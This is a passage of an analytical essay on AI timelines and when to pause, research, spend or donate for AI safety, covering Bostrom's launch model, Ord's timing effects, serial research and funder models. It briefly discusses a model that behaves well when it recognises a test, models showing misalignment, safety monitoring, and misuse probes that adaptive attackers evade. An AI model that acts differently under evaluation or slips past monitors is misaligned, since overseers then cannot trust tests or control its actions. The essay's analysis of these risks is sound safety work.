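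The overall benefit is small in every example, at most 3.6% in the model's measure of value. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Researchers might also learn from real tests what to fix. But he stresses that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Dangerous systems must also fail the tests more often than safe ones. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass however dangerous it was, and the developers would then launch early in the cases where they should wait.

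### Objections to counting only people now alive

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, most of the criticism concerned whose interests it counts. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that a count of life-years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. He compared the model to a planner who decides on a patient's surgery without asking the patient. He also expected people to cite the paper as a general argument for going faster.

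Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his whole position, but he thinks it may be part of a more complex and plausible one, so its implications are worth knowing. He said that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of extinction risk he had left for later. He also accepted that people might well misuse the paper.

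Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the view too implausible to deserve this much attention. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the assumption behind them. Bostrom pointed out that the assumption is in the title. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, so the assumption is closer to real policy than pure concern for the distant future is. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

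Habryka is right about that difference, and one reader's calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. The longer wait lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the launch risk from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the best launch date is at least 28 years away in every case of the basic model. The recommendation to launch early therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight, not just less weight than people now alive.

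Another reader applied the 97% limit to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. The simple model equates this with a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Bostrom replied that the limit shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people by lottery could be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the average results were the same.

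Several readers questioned the assumed benefits. The rich might keep the new medicine for themselves. If only a tenth of people gained the longer life and the rest kept their 40 years, the 97% limit would fall to 77%. A failed launch might also lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and the model includes no such outcome. Others asked why the model gives so little weight to other ways of saving lives, such as ordinary research on ageing or preserving people's brains in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay, but he thought social obstacles would limit brain preservation and noted that research on ageing had been slow so far.

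In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, rather than after a fixed wait. A year of successful research brings the risk closer to that level, so the launch isn't put off forever. A reader had worried that it would be, because a population that always has 40 years left on average would always choose to wait another three.

### Whether the other dangers stand still

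Both models treat the background hazard as something that continues at a steady rate until the launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it depends on the level of technology. If δ(t) is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe at time t, the chance of surviving forever is

S∞ = e^(−∫δ(t)dt)

so what matters is the total area under the risk curve. If the world is passing through a dangerous stage on the way to a safer one, faster progress shortens that stage and reduces the area. Freezing technology at a level with any steady risk makes a catastrophe certain in the end. At 0.1% a year, for example, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%.

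This is an argument against permanent halts more than against a ten-year delay, which at that rate would add only about one percentage point of risk. It also concerns speeding up all technology together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that it can fail if safety improves on its own schedule while other technology speeds up. They find that speeding up has an ambiguous effect on one-off dangers, such as launching a risky technology. If a dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever people run it, running it sooner does not change the total risk.

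By the same reasoning, postponing a launch makes it safer only if safety research continues while development of the dangerous capabilities is paused. If a halt also deprived researchers of the models they need to study, k would fall. If it fell from 10% a year to 2%, with a background hazard of 0.1%, people would have to wait about 71 years for the risk to drop from 20% to the level at which they should launch, and that level would be nearly 5% instead of 1%.

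### From two weeks to a decade

How long a pause can last depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says the present lead is only a few months. On his numbers, that might cover phase 2a and cut the launch risk by about 30%, but it wouldn't cover phase 2b.

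A government could impose a longer pause, and an international agreement could impose an even longer one, but both carry more risk of going wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computing power could keep growing during the pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. A temporary ban might become permanent. A pause that comes too early might make people less willing to accept one later. One reader replied that most of these are ways a pause could fail, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. This is a fair reply to the claim that even a successful pause would be harmful, but a government still has to consider how likely its own pause is to fail.

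The pauses so far have been short. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its defences and attack its own systems to find weaknesses. It also began monitoring its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

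OpenAI's stronger defences and monitoring may make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage, but they don't show whether the models have become better aligned, so we can't use them to estimate how much launch risk a week of pausing removes. Even if risk fell by 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for phase 2a, a two-week pause would lower a 20% risk only to about 19%.

The AI 2040 scenario, published in July, recommends a far longer delay, under a course it calls Plan A. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the change to superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, they would jointly control the supply of AI chips, audit data centres and share their research. Even with the slowdown, the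 scenario's economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Growth like that might improve medicine and so lower the background hazard during the delay.

By a rough test based on the success curves, a delay of this length is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of success by more than e^(hT), where h is the annual hazard and T is the delay in years. For ten years, the factor is 1.01 at a hazard of 0.1%, 1.08 at the present death rate of about 0.8% and 1.28 at Bostrom's 2.5%. Someone who puts the chance of success at 50% today would need to expect at least 50.5%, 54% or 64% after the delay. The 2022 estimate of one percentage point a year gives 60%, which is enough at the first two hazards but not at the third.

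That estimate is a guess about ordinary research, and Plan A's supporters expect more from a decade of careful work with stronger models. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that governments will adopt the plan but thinks even a partial or poorly executed version would help. On Bostrom's hazard, a 30-year halt must more than double the chance of success, a much larger improvement than a ten-year halt needs. This is impossible if the chance starts at 50%, since it would have to exceed 100%, but a 1% chance would only have to rise above 2%.

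Plan A also considers a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. It is sympathetic to the idea but argues that an agreement to stop entirely would be hard to win support for and likely to break down. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the greater danger is that people working on alignment with AI help would reach the wrong answer and go ahead anyway. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, and thinks a slowdown would be valuable mainly as a chance to find evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down. On his view, even a ten-year slowdown with little progress on alignment could be worth having.

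## Whether to work and spend early or late

Most researchers and donors cannot move the deadline, but they can choose when to act before it. The success curves so far depend only on total effort, so a researcher-year adds as much at the start of the window as at the end. In practice, timing can make the same work several times more or less valuable. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) described one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

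### Ord's five effects

The case for waiting rests on nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another danger was worse, that the real problem lay in a different part of AI, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. People who start later waste less of their effort on the wrong problem, and they have better tools.

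Four effects favour starting early:

- Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. The earlier this happens, the more of the field's work benefits.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, better management or political influence. An early gain pays off over more years.
- Growth means using labour now to bring in more labour or money later. Ord thought one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. But growth levels off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and growing too fast can change its values or make it collapse.
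- Serial depth is the number of steps that people must take one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper until the ninth is in place.

Ord guessed that specific research done at the time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. The difficulty of foreseeing what will matter is less of a problem for money, influence and supporters, because people can redirect them later. He therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

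He allowed some exceptions. Early research can show whether a danger is real, make the subject respectable among academics and give a movement something to recruit people for. Readers in 2014 took these points further. One argued that a movement that only talks about research will attract people who like to talk about research, and that trying a problem teaches things that planning would not. The reader also warned that a movement may disband before it does the work it has postponed.

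All of this advice assumed that there was a long time left. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. So he thought most of the risk from AI was at least 25 to 35 years away.

### The same advice with less time

Ord's median is now 2038, about 12 years away, and some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research next year. The table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It assumes that Ord's two guesses, a tenfold penalty on early research and a tenfold bonus for early growth, both build up at a steady rate over 30 years. It compares an hour's work today with an hour of specific research just before the deadline, which is given a value of 1.

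| Years until the deadline | Specific research today | Growth work today |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With 30 years left, an hour of growth work is worth a hundred times as much as an hour of research. With five years left, it is worth only about twice as much, before allowing for training time. A recruit who needs two years to become useful adds nothing in a two-year window, and a long degree has the same problem. Course setting loses less of its value when time is short because a field can sometimes change direction within weeks, although less work remains to benefit from the change.

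The steady rate probably favors early research too much. A distant danger is hard to see because of the AI progress still to come, and the number of years is only a proxy for that progress. If Anthropic is now making progress twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates, two years now contain as much change as four did before, and work fitted closely to today's models could go out of date quickly. But researchers can now experiment on systems that nobody had in 2014. We think nearsightedness has become a much weaker reason to put off alignment research, though it is still a reason to prefer methods that would carry over to the next generation of models.

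Even on Ord's original timetable, the decade for building up resources ended in 2024. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought the essay back to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. He asked whether the movement had followed the right course, and polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One reader leaned towards yes, but was wary of being very confident because that would mean questioning a marked success. This reader thought the movement still seemed to lack the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and seemed to have several times drained people and money from projects that were growing well. Another admired an outside group that had persuaded Harvard students to look for meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. A third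 said their answer depended largely on their view that people with short AI timelines had too much influence on the discussion.

A few comments made with hindsight can't settle the question, and the last of them shows that the answer still depends on the deadline. That month, Ord worried that the movement had swung too far towards early deadlines. In *Propose a debate topic*, a thread on the same forum, he wrote that what should have been a hedge against early AI had become "more of a full-on bet". According to Wiblin, Ord still wanted governments to build institutions and negotiate treaties that may take many years, while hedging against early AI.

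### Steps that hiring cannot shorten

Serial depth is the one effect that becomes more important as the window shrinks. Suppose alignment requires ten steps that must be done in sequence, and each takes a year. In a five-year window, researchers finish five steps and fail. Ten times the budget makes no difference, because the extra staff can't start step six until step five is finished. A four-year delay would still leave them one step short, but a five-year delay would let them finish all ten and succeed.

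In general, if there are n steps and none can take less than m years, then

P(T, E) = 0 whenever T < nm

however large the effort E is. For anyone with ten years left and ten steps to take, starting a year late is fatal.

Nobody knows how many steps alignment needs, so the chance of finishing rises gradually with the time available. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, and a fully staffed field completes one step a year, it has a 25% chance of finishing in five years. Each further year adds five percentage points. Once each step is going as fast as it can, more researchers don't improve the chance, but each year's delay in starting lowers it by five points.

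In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment depends heavily on work that can't be sped up by adding people. He was responding to researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work advances alignment even more. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Large teams can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, regardless of how many people work on them. These four can be done in parallel, so alignment takes at least 25 years. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years and makes success impossible, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

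Soares thinks many people can study how existing models behave at once, but that the search for the right concepts for understanding minds is not so easy to divide. He points to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to withdraw for years and rethink the subject. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with flawed concepts before anyone can replace them. A field that needs three rounds of this is unlikely to complete them in five years.

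He also doubts that leading alignment researchers speed each other up. Each tends to set off in a new direction, and assistants might at best double one leader's pace. If every direction would succeed after 30 years, adding more of them wouldn't bring success any closer. He accepts that directions really differ in length, so newcomers help a little. How much they help depends on how many there are already. If each direction is equally likely to take anything from 10 to 50 years and all of them start together, the quickest of n takes on average

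10 + 40/(n + 1) years

That is 30 years for one direction, 18 for four, 14 for nine and 11 for thirty-nine. The time saved by each newcomer shrinks from years to months, and the total never falls below ten years.

Readers pointed out that all these examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can be divided among many people, which has let wartime governments speed it up enormously. The reply was that engineers need to know roughly what they are building, and that alignment hadn't reached that stage. One reader asked Soares for numbers and guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly what AGI will consist of and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. By that guess, losing two years would be far from a matter of life and death. Another reader asked whether anyone had estimated what share of alignment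 research is serial, and nobody offered a figure.

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any of his other effects. People obviously shouldn't save all their research for the last possible year, but he couldn't say how much earlier it had to start. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how to weigh an earlier start against the risk of working on the wrong problem. The difference between his two years and Soares's 25 hardly affected what anyone should do next in 2014, but with five years left it determines whether success is possible.

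Soares took his timings from human researchers, and AI has since made some kinds of thinking much faster, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. But alignment also involves training runs, experiments and waiting to see how systems behave in use. Suppose AI does the thinking in the earlier example's ten one-year steps ten times as fast but leaves everything else unchanged. The whole sequence then takes 3.7 years if thinking makes up 70% of each step, which fits into a five-year window, but 6.4 years if thinking makes up 40%, which is too long.

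### Danger that begins before the deadline

If AI could cause a catastrophe at any point during the window, rather than only at a single deadline, there is another reason to act early, because safety knowledge protects only the part of the window that is left. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes this effect in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among capabilities research (50% by default), safety research (5%) and paying customers (45%). The company takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts, and the hazard rises over that period.

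In the model, safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, so a discovery in the second month gives 16 months of protection, compared with two months for a discovery in the sixteenth. Customers also get more value from each unit of computing power as AI models improve, so they lose less if the company takes some of it from them early. Gan concludes that a company that diverts computing power from customers to extra safety research should do more of it near the start. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting estimate.

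These percentages follow from assumed risks, and they show the total benefit of the extra research, not just the benefit of its timing. The advice to start early also fails if safety research becomes more productive fast enough as models improve. Bostrom's argument for a pause at the end makes a similar assumption, since he expects the fastest progress once researchers can examine the finished system. A company that agrees with him should keep more of its computing power in reserve.

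### How fast a single funder should spend

Donors face a similar choice, except that unspent money earns a return. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. The funder can spend on research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, or on influence over the companies and governments that shape AI, and invests the rest.

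With their best-guess inputs, the stock of research R changes at the rate

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

where x is yearly spending on research. The exponent means that doubling the year's budget buys only 23% more research that year. If we ignore the small loss from ageing, $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year. A funder therefore has reason to spend something every year and to avoid bursts. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.

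Research and influence together make up preparedness, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of it. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then. The last factor accounts for a 2% yearly chance that another catastrophe or something unforeseen makes the work useless. The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. Where the essay gives more than one figure, the table shows the range.

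| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending 3% at most. An earlier deadline raises the best rate in every row. The effect of difficulty depends on the deadline. A funder at the flat bottom of the S-curve should save until it can afford to reach the steep part if it has decades left, but it has little reason to save if it has only a few years. A funder should also spend faster if other catastrophes are more likely or if it starts with more money.

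Two results surprised the authors. Adding six months' warning of AGI, with a tenth of the money spendable in that time, raised the best rate of spending beforehand, although the chance to make a last effort might be expected to favour saving. It also increased the model's measure of success by 36%. They also found that the best rate rises both when existing research makes further research cheaper and when it makes it more expensive, which was their way of representing serial work. They couldn't yet explain this second result. The model can't represent the ten-step problem, because it sets no minimum time for a step and so enough money always buys some progress this year.

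The exact rates deserve little confidence. Cook said he had thought about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. One input, that research loses 3% of its usefulness a year, seems inconsistent with his reasoning. He guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, but a 3% annual loss would leave 43%. When he replaced single guesses with ranges for nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate fell to 4% to 6% a year. With one change of rate allowed, it was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He based this on few simulated cases.

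One reviewer thought the approach was sound for a funder who controls the whole budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after the warning depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results excluded this spending. The reviewer added that with several funders the problem becomes a game in which each responds to what the others do. Another reader suspected that funders were already paying for every project that seemed worthwhile, in which case much faster spending might do harm.

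Some of the model's inputs are also out of date. More than half of the wealth behind the 2022 estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after the essay appeared. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the chance of success from about 32% to 22%. The earliest deadline in the model had a median of 2030, which is later than the November forecasts. The direction of the result is still useful, in that an early deadline calls for faster spending unless something else makes money much more valuable later.

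### Why a simpler model spent less

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, by Michael Dickens, presents an earlier model that also recommends faster spending for earlier deadlines, but at much lower rates. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, and each has a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Everyone dies if donors have not funded enough research when AGI arrives. If they have, they can spend what is left on themselves or give it away.

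If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even if the median is ten years away, they should spend just 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't come.

Much of the gap between the two models comes from how they value leftover money. Dickens's donors get more out of a good future if they have savings, so every dollar spent on safety has a cost even when it helps. In an earlier draft of his model, which gave savings no value, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, and sometimes all of it at once. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success, so it gains nothing from having money left at the end.

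The models also differ in how money turns into research. In Dickens's model, donors can convert any sum into research instantly, so they lose nothing by spending nothing for a decade and heavily in the next, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's, spending a lot in a short time is wasteful. Dickens listed instant conversion as an unrealistic assumption, and this assumption matters most when the deadline is close and new projects have no time to grow.

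A reader asked what the simpler model would imply for labour if recruitment replaced investment. Dickens tried a median AGI date of 2050, a 20% yearly return on recruitment and a starting workforce with 1% of the required capacity. The model put everyone into recruitment until 2050. This is an extreme form of Ord's advice and shows its risk, because there would be an even chance that AGI arrived before anyone had done any research. However, Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

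His newer model gives very different advice. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that his money will no longer matter once AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give away an equal amount each year until then. As he doesn't, he divides the money among the possible dates. If five and ten years are equally likely, half of his money goes out over five years and half over ten, so he gives 15% of his starting wealth a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. In general, the share for year T is the sum of

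p(t)/t

over all years t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability that the change comes in year t. With a median of seven years, he should give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that.

The deadline is only a little closer than in the older model's ten-year case, where the recommendation was 5%, so most of the increase must come from the other assumptions. Dickens also assumes equal yearly giving in the newer model and doesn't show that it is best. He chose it as a compromise because early gifts can compound, late ones benefit from better information, and he doesn't know which matters more. These considerations are much the same as Ord's growth and nearsightedness.

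The newer model also ignores investment returns. Dickens normally assumes 5% a year after inflation, which would change its results little. One reader thought the omission was serious and suggested that funds that bet on AI might earn 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few excellent years are a poor guide to the next few, since shares that have done very well over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

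### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The case for saving is much stronger if returns are as high as that reader expected. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times for donors who foresee transformative AI. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI and do a growing share of mental work, because donors could then hire AI workers in place of scarce people. The argument is much weaker for small donors.

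MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), written for the grantmaking platform Manifund, proposed 30% to 50%. Spread over a little under three and a half years, MacAskill's figure is roughly 1.5% of the original budget a year, and Carol N's is roughly 9% to 15%.

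Whether high returns justify waiting depends on how well donors could turn a sudden fortune into useful work. As a rough calculation, suppose a donor's money grows tenfold by January 2033. On Kokotajlo's March figures, there is a 37% chance that the deadline will not have passed by then. If research rises in proportion to spending, waiting is worth 3.7 times as much as spending today. But with Cook and Corlouer's exponent, ten times the money buys only twice as much research in a given year, and waiting is worth about 0.7 times as much. If the money grows a hundredfold, waiting is worth about 1.5 times as much, even with that exponent. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI workers to make it much easier to put a sudden fortune to good use.

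Carol N objects to waiting because many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their fortunes will grow at the same rate. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding, but if it waits for a tenfold return, its $10 billion could be 1% of annual funding of $1 trillion. She also objects to giving AI systems enormous sums to solve alignment, which sounds to her like letting AI take over. She would rather spend while people still have power, for instance on elections that decide who governs during the intelligence explosion.

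The two sides are partly planning for different deadlines. MacAskill doesn't regard AGI as the deadline for donors to spend their money. A commenter on the exchange noted that he hardly mentions risk in the podcast, and attributed this to his view that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. If so, much of the important spending comes after alignment has succeeded. But a donor who wants to help alignment succeed can't use money that becomes available after a misaligned AI has taken over.

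MacAskill and Carol N agree on more than you would expect from their percentages. MacAskill thinks the best use of money now will often be helping donors give more, and give it better, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do much of this, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need practice at choosing between them. MacAskill also worries, against his own argument, that good philanthropy may depend on lessons that people can only learn one after another in the real world, however much AI labour they can buy.

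## Choosing between fast-payoff and slow-payoff research

Donors can save money for later, but researchers can't save their time. They have to choose a project now, and some of the projects open to them will pay off within a year while others will take ten. To compare two projects, a researcher can estimate how much each would raise the chance of success in every possible window, then weight each gain by the probability of that window. If window i has probability pᵢ and the project would add bᵢ to the chance of success in it, the project's value is

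V = Σ pᵢbᵢ

In the simplest case, a project adds nothing if the window is shorter than its payoff lag L, and adds the same benefit B in every longer window. Its value is then

V = B × S(L)

Ord applied this reasoning to books. After writing one on existential risk, he thought the deadline was too close to write another, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. He allows five years for a book to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and reach readers. He forecasts only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. If the chance were 50%, the book would keep half its value and would need twice the benefit of an immediate project to be equally good.

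Two projects often differ in value by more than a factor of two. Ord notes that a person's best option is commonly several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for the deadline.

Fast projects can also come too late, so the choice depends on the ratio between the two values of S. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a project that starts now keeps 72% of its value if its lag is two years, 37% if it is six and 24% if it is ten. A six-year project therefore has to be about twice as good as a two-year one to be worth as much, and a ten-year project three times as good. On the November forecasts, projects lose value much faster. If the deadline is AI that can automate all white-collar work, even a one-year project keeps only 35% to 65% of its value.

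### A comparison that can go either way

In the simple formula, a project is worth the same in every window it reaches. In the next example, its value can differ between windows. The deadline falls in 2, 5 or 12 years, and the table shows how many percentage points each project adds to the chance of success in each case.

| Project | 2 years (25% likely) | 5 years (35% likely) | 12 years (40% likely) | Weighted total |
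|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Fast, allowing for other people's work | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Slow, allowing for other people's work | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In the first two rows the slow project wins, although it has a 60% chance of coming too late. In the last two rows, which account for what other people will do, the fast project wins easily. Other people get less done in a short window, so fast work adds more there. In a long window, they would probably have done part of the slow project anyway, so the researcher who takes it on adds only half as much.

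The change to the slow project decides the result. If only the fast project's figures change, the slow one still comes out ahead, 1.2 to 1.05, but losing an eighth of its effect would then make the two equal. A researcher drawn to a slow project should therefore spend some time finding out whether anyone else is likely to do it. If nobody is, the slow project keeps its three points and remains the better choice.

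A whole field can do both kinds of research. If returns are logarithmic and the weighted totals measure what a doubling of effort adds in each kind of work, the field does best by dividing its people in proportion to the totals. Under that rule, 55% of them should do slow work with the first pair of figures and 36% with the second. So an argument that reverses the best choice for one person may justify moving only about a fifth of the field.

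### A master's degree under four assumptions

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin applies four versions of the calculation to one career choice. Someone could study public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their record would matter more.

The first version uses a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033. Without the degree, the person works for seven years. With it, they work for five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without the degree. That also comes to seven, so the options tie.

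The second version replaces the date with a probability distribution over dates, and the degree comes out slightly ahead. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the student loses two years of work and gets nothing back. If it arrives after 2036, the degree adds the equivalent of 1.2 years of work. The degree comes out ahead only because late dates are probable enough to make up for the larger losses on early ones.

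Levin next weights the years by Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance. The student misses the 15% of total importance that falls before 2029 but becomes 40% more effective for the 45% that falls in 2029–2036. That gain equals 18% of the total, so the degree comes out ahead by a clearer margin than before.

Finally, Levin triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third, because he thinks one person's work can achieve more when the deadline is early. The years before 2029 then have 44% of the total weight, 2029–2036 has 43% and later years have 13%. The student now misses 44% and gains only 17%, so the degree is a much worse choice.

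Levin says these last weights, which come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, may be totally wrong. But the degree loses as soon as the early years count for more than 1.2 times as much as the middle ones, which is far less than a threefold weight. It would also lose without any extra weight if just over two percentage points of importance moved from 2029–2036 to the years before 2029. The November forecasts have since made the likely dates earlier, so we expect the degree to lose on the third version too.

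A slow research project with the same lag as a degree would do worse. Levin points out that a degree is fairly flexible, because a graduate can use it in whatever situation they find. Someone doing research for a distant deadline also has to guess how developers will be building AI by then.

### Doing the fast work first

Many people who favour fast work want to postpone slow work rather than give it up. The fast work has to be done now if the deadline is near, and if the deadline turns out to be far away, there will be time for the slow work afterwards.

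This is a strong argument when the same people would have to do both. Take a team with a two-year project and a six-year project, and use Kokotajlo's March figures again:

| Order | Chance that the two-year project is in time | Chance that the six-year project is in time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year project first | 72% | about 30% |
| Six-year project first | about 30% | 37% |

Starting with the slow project raises its chance of being in time by 7 percentage points and lowers the fast project's by 42. The slow project should therefore come first only if it is at least about six times as valuable as the fast one. If the team could do only one of them, the slow project would need to be only about twice as valuable. A team that can do both should do the slow project second if it is three or four times as valuable, even though it would choose that project if it could do only one.

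The argument is much weaker for a project that needs little work and a lot of waiting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) says that some work for long windows loses value if people put it off, and several of its examples are of this kind. Candidates for state or junior national office may need years to gain influence, and an AI safety community in China would take a long time to develop. Suppose the team's six-year project needs only three months of the team's work, all at the start. Doing that work first lowers the fast project's chance of being in time by about 2 percentage points, but postponing it for two years lowers the slow project's chance by 7. The team should therefore start the slow project at once unless the fast one is more than three times as valuable.

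Some work also has a last useful starting date. In the example with deadlines in 2, 5 or 12 years, an eight-year project must begin by year four to be ready for the latest deadline. A team can therefore wait to see whether AI arrives in year two and still finish in time. If AI doesn't arrive then, the chance of the 12-year deadline rises from 40% to 53%, which makes the slow project look better. But a team that also waits for the five-year deadline to pass will finish in year 13, a year late.

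Researchers who postpone slow work may also never start it. If they always expect the deadline in about two years, they will always have another fast project to do first. A field that plans to postpone slow work could guard against this by deciding in advance when to start it, or by having a few people start now.

### How long methods have taken to reach deployed models

Past work gives some evidence of how long alignment research takes to pay off. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, published in June 2017, described how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained on human feedback the default for developers who used its models, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. The lag was about four and a half years, or around three and a half if we count the test version that some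 customers already had.

Activation probes took longer. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something specific in a model's internal activity, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the simplest kind to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. About nine years later, Google uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a second language model doing the same job. But probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, so Kramár and colleagues had to design new types. Even these did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

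Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise as concepts, produced useful results sooner. Researchers began applying them to small language models in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how the company used them in tests before releasing the model in September 2025. These were Anthropic's first pre-release tests to include methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

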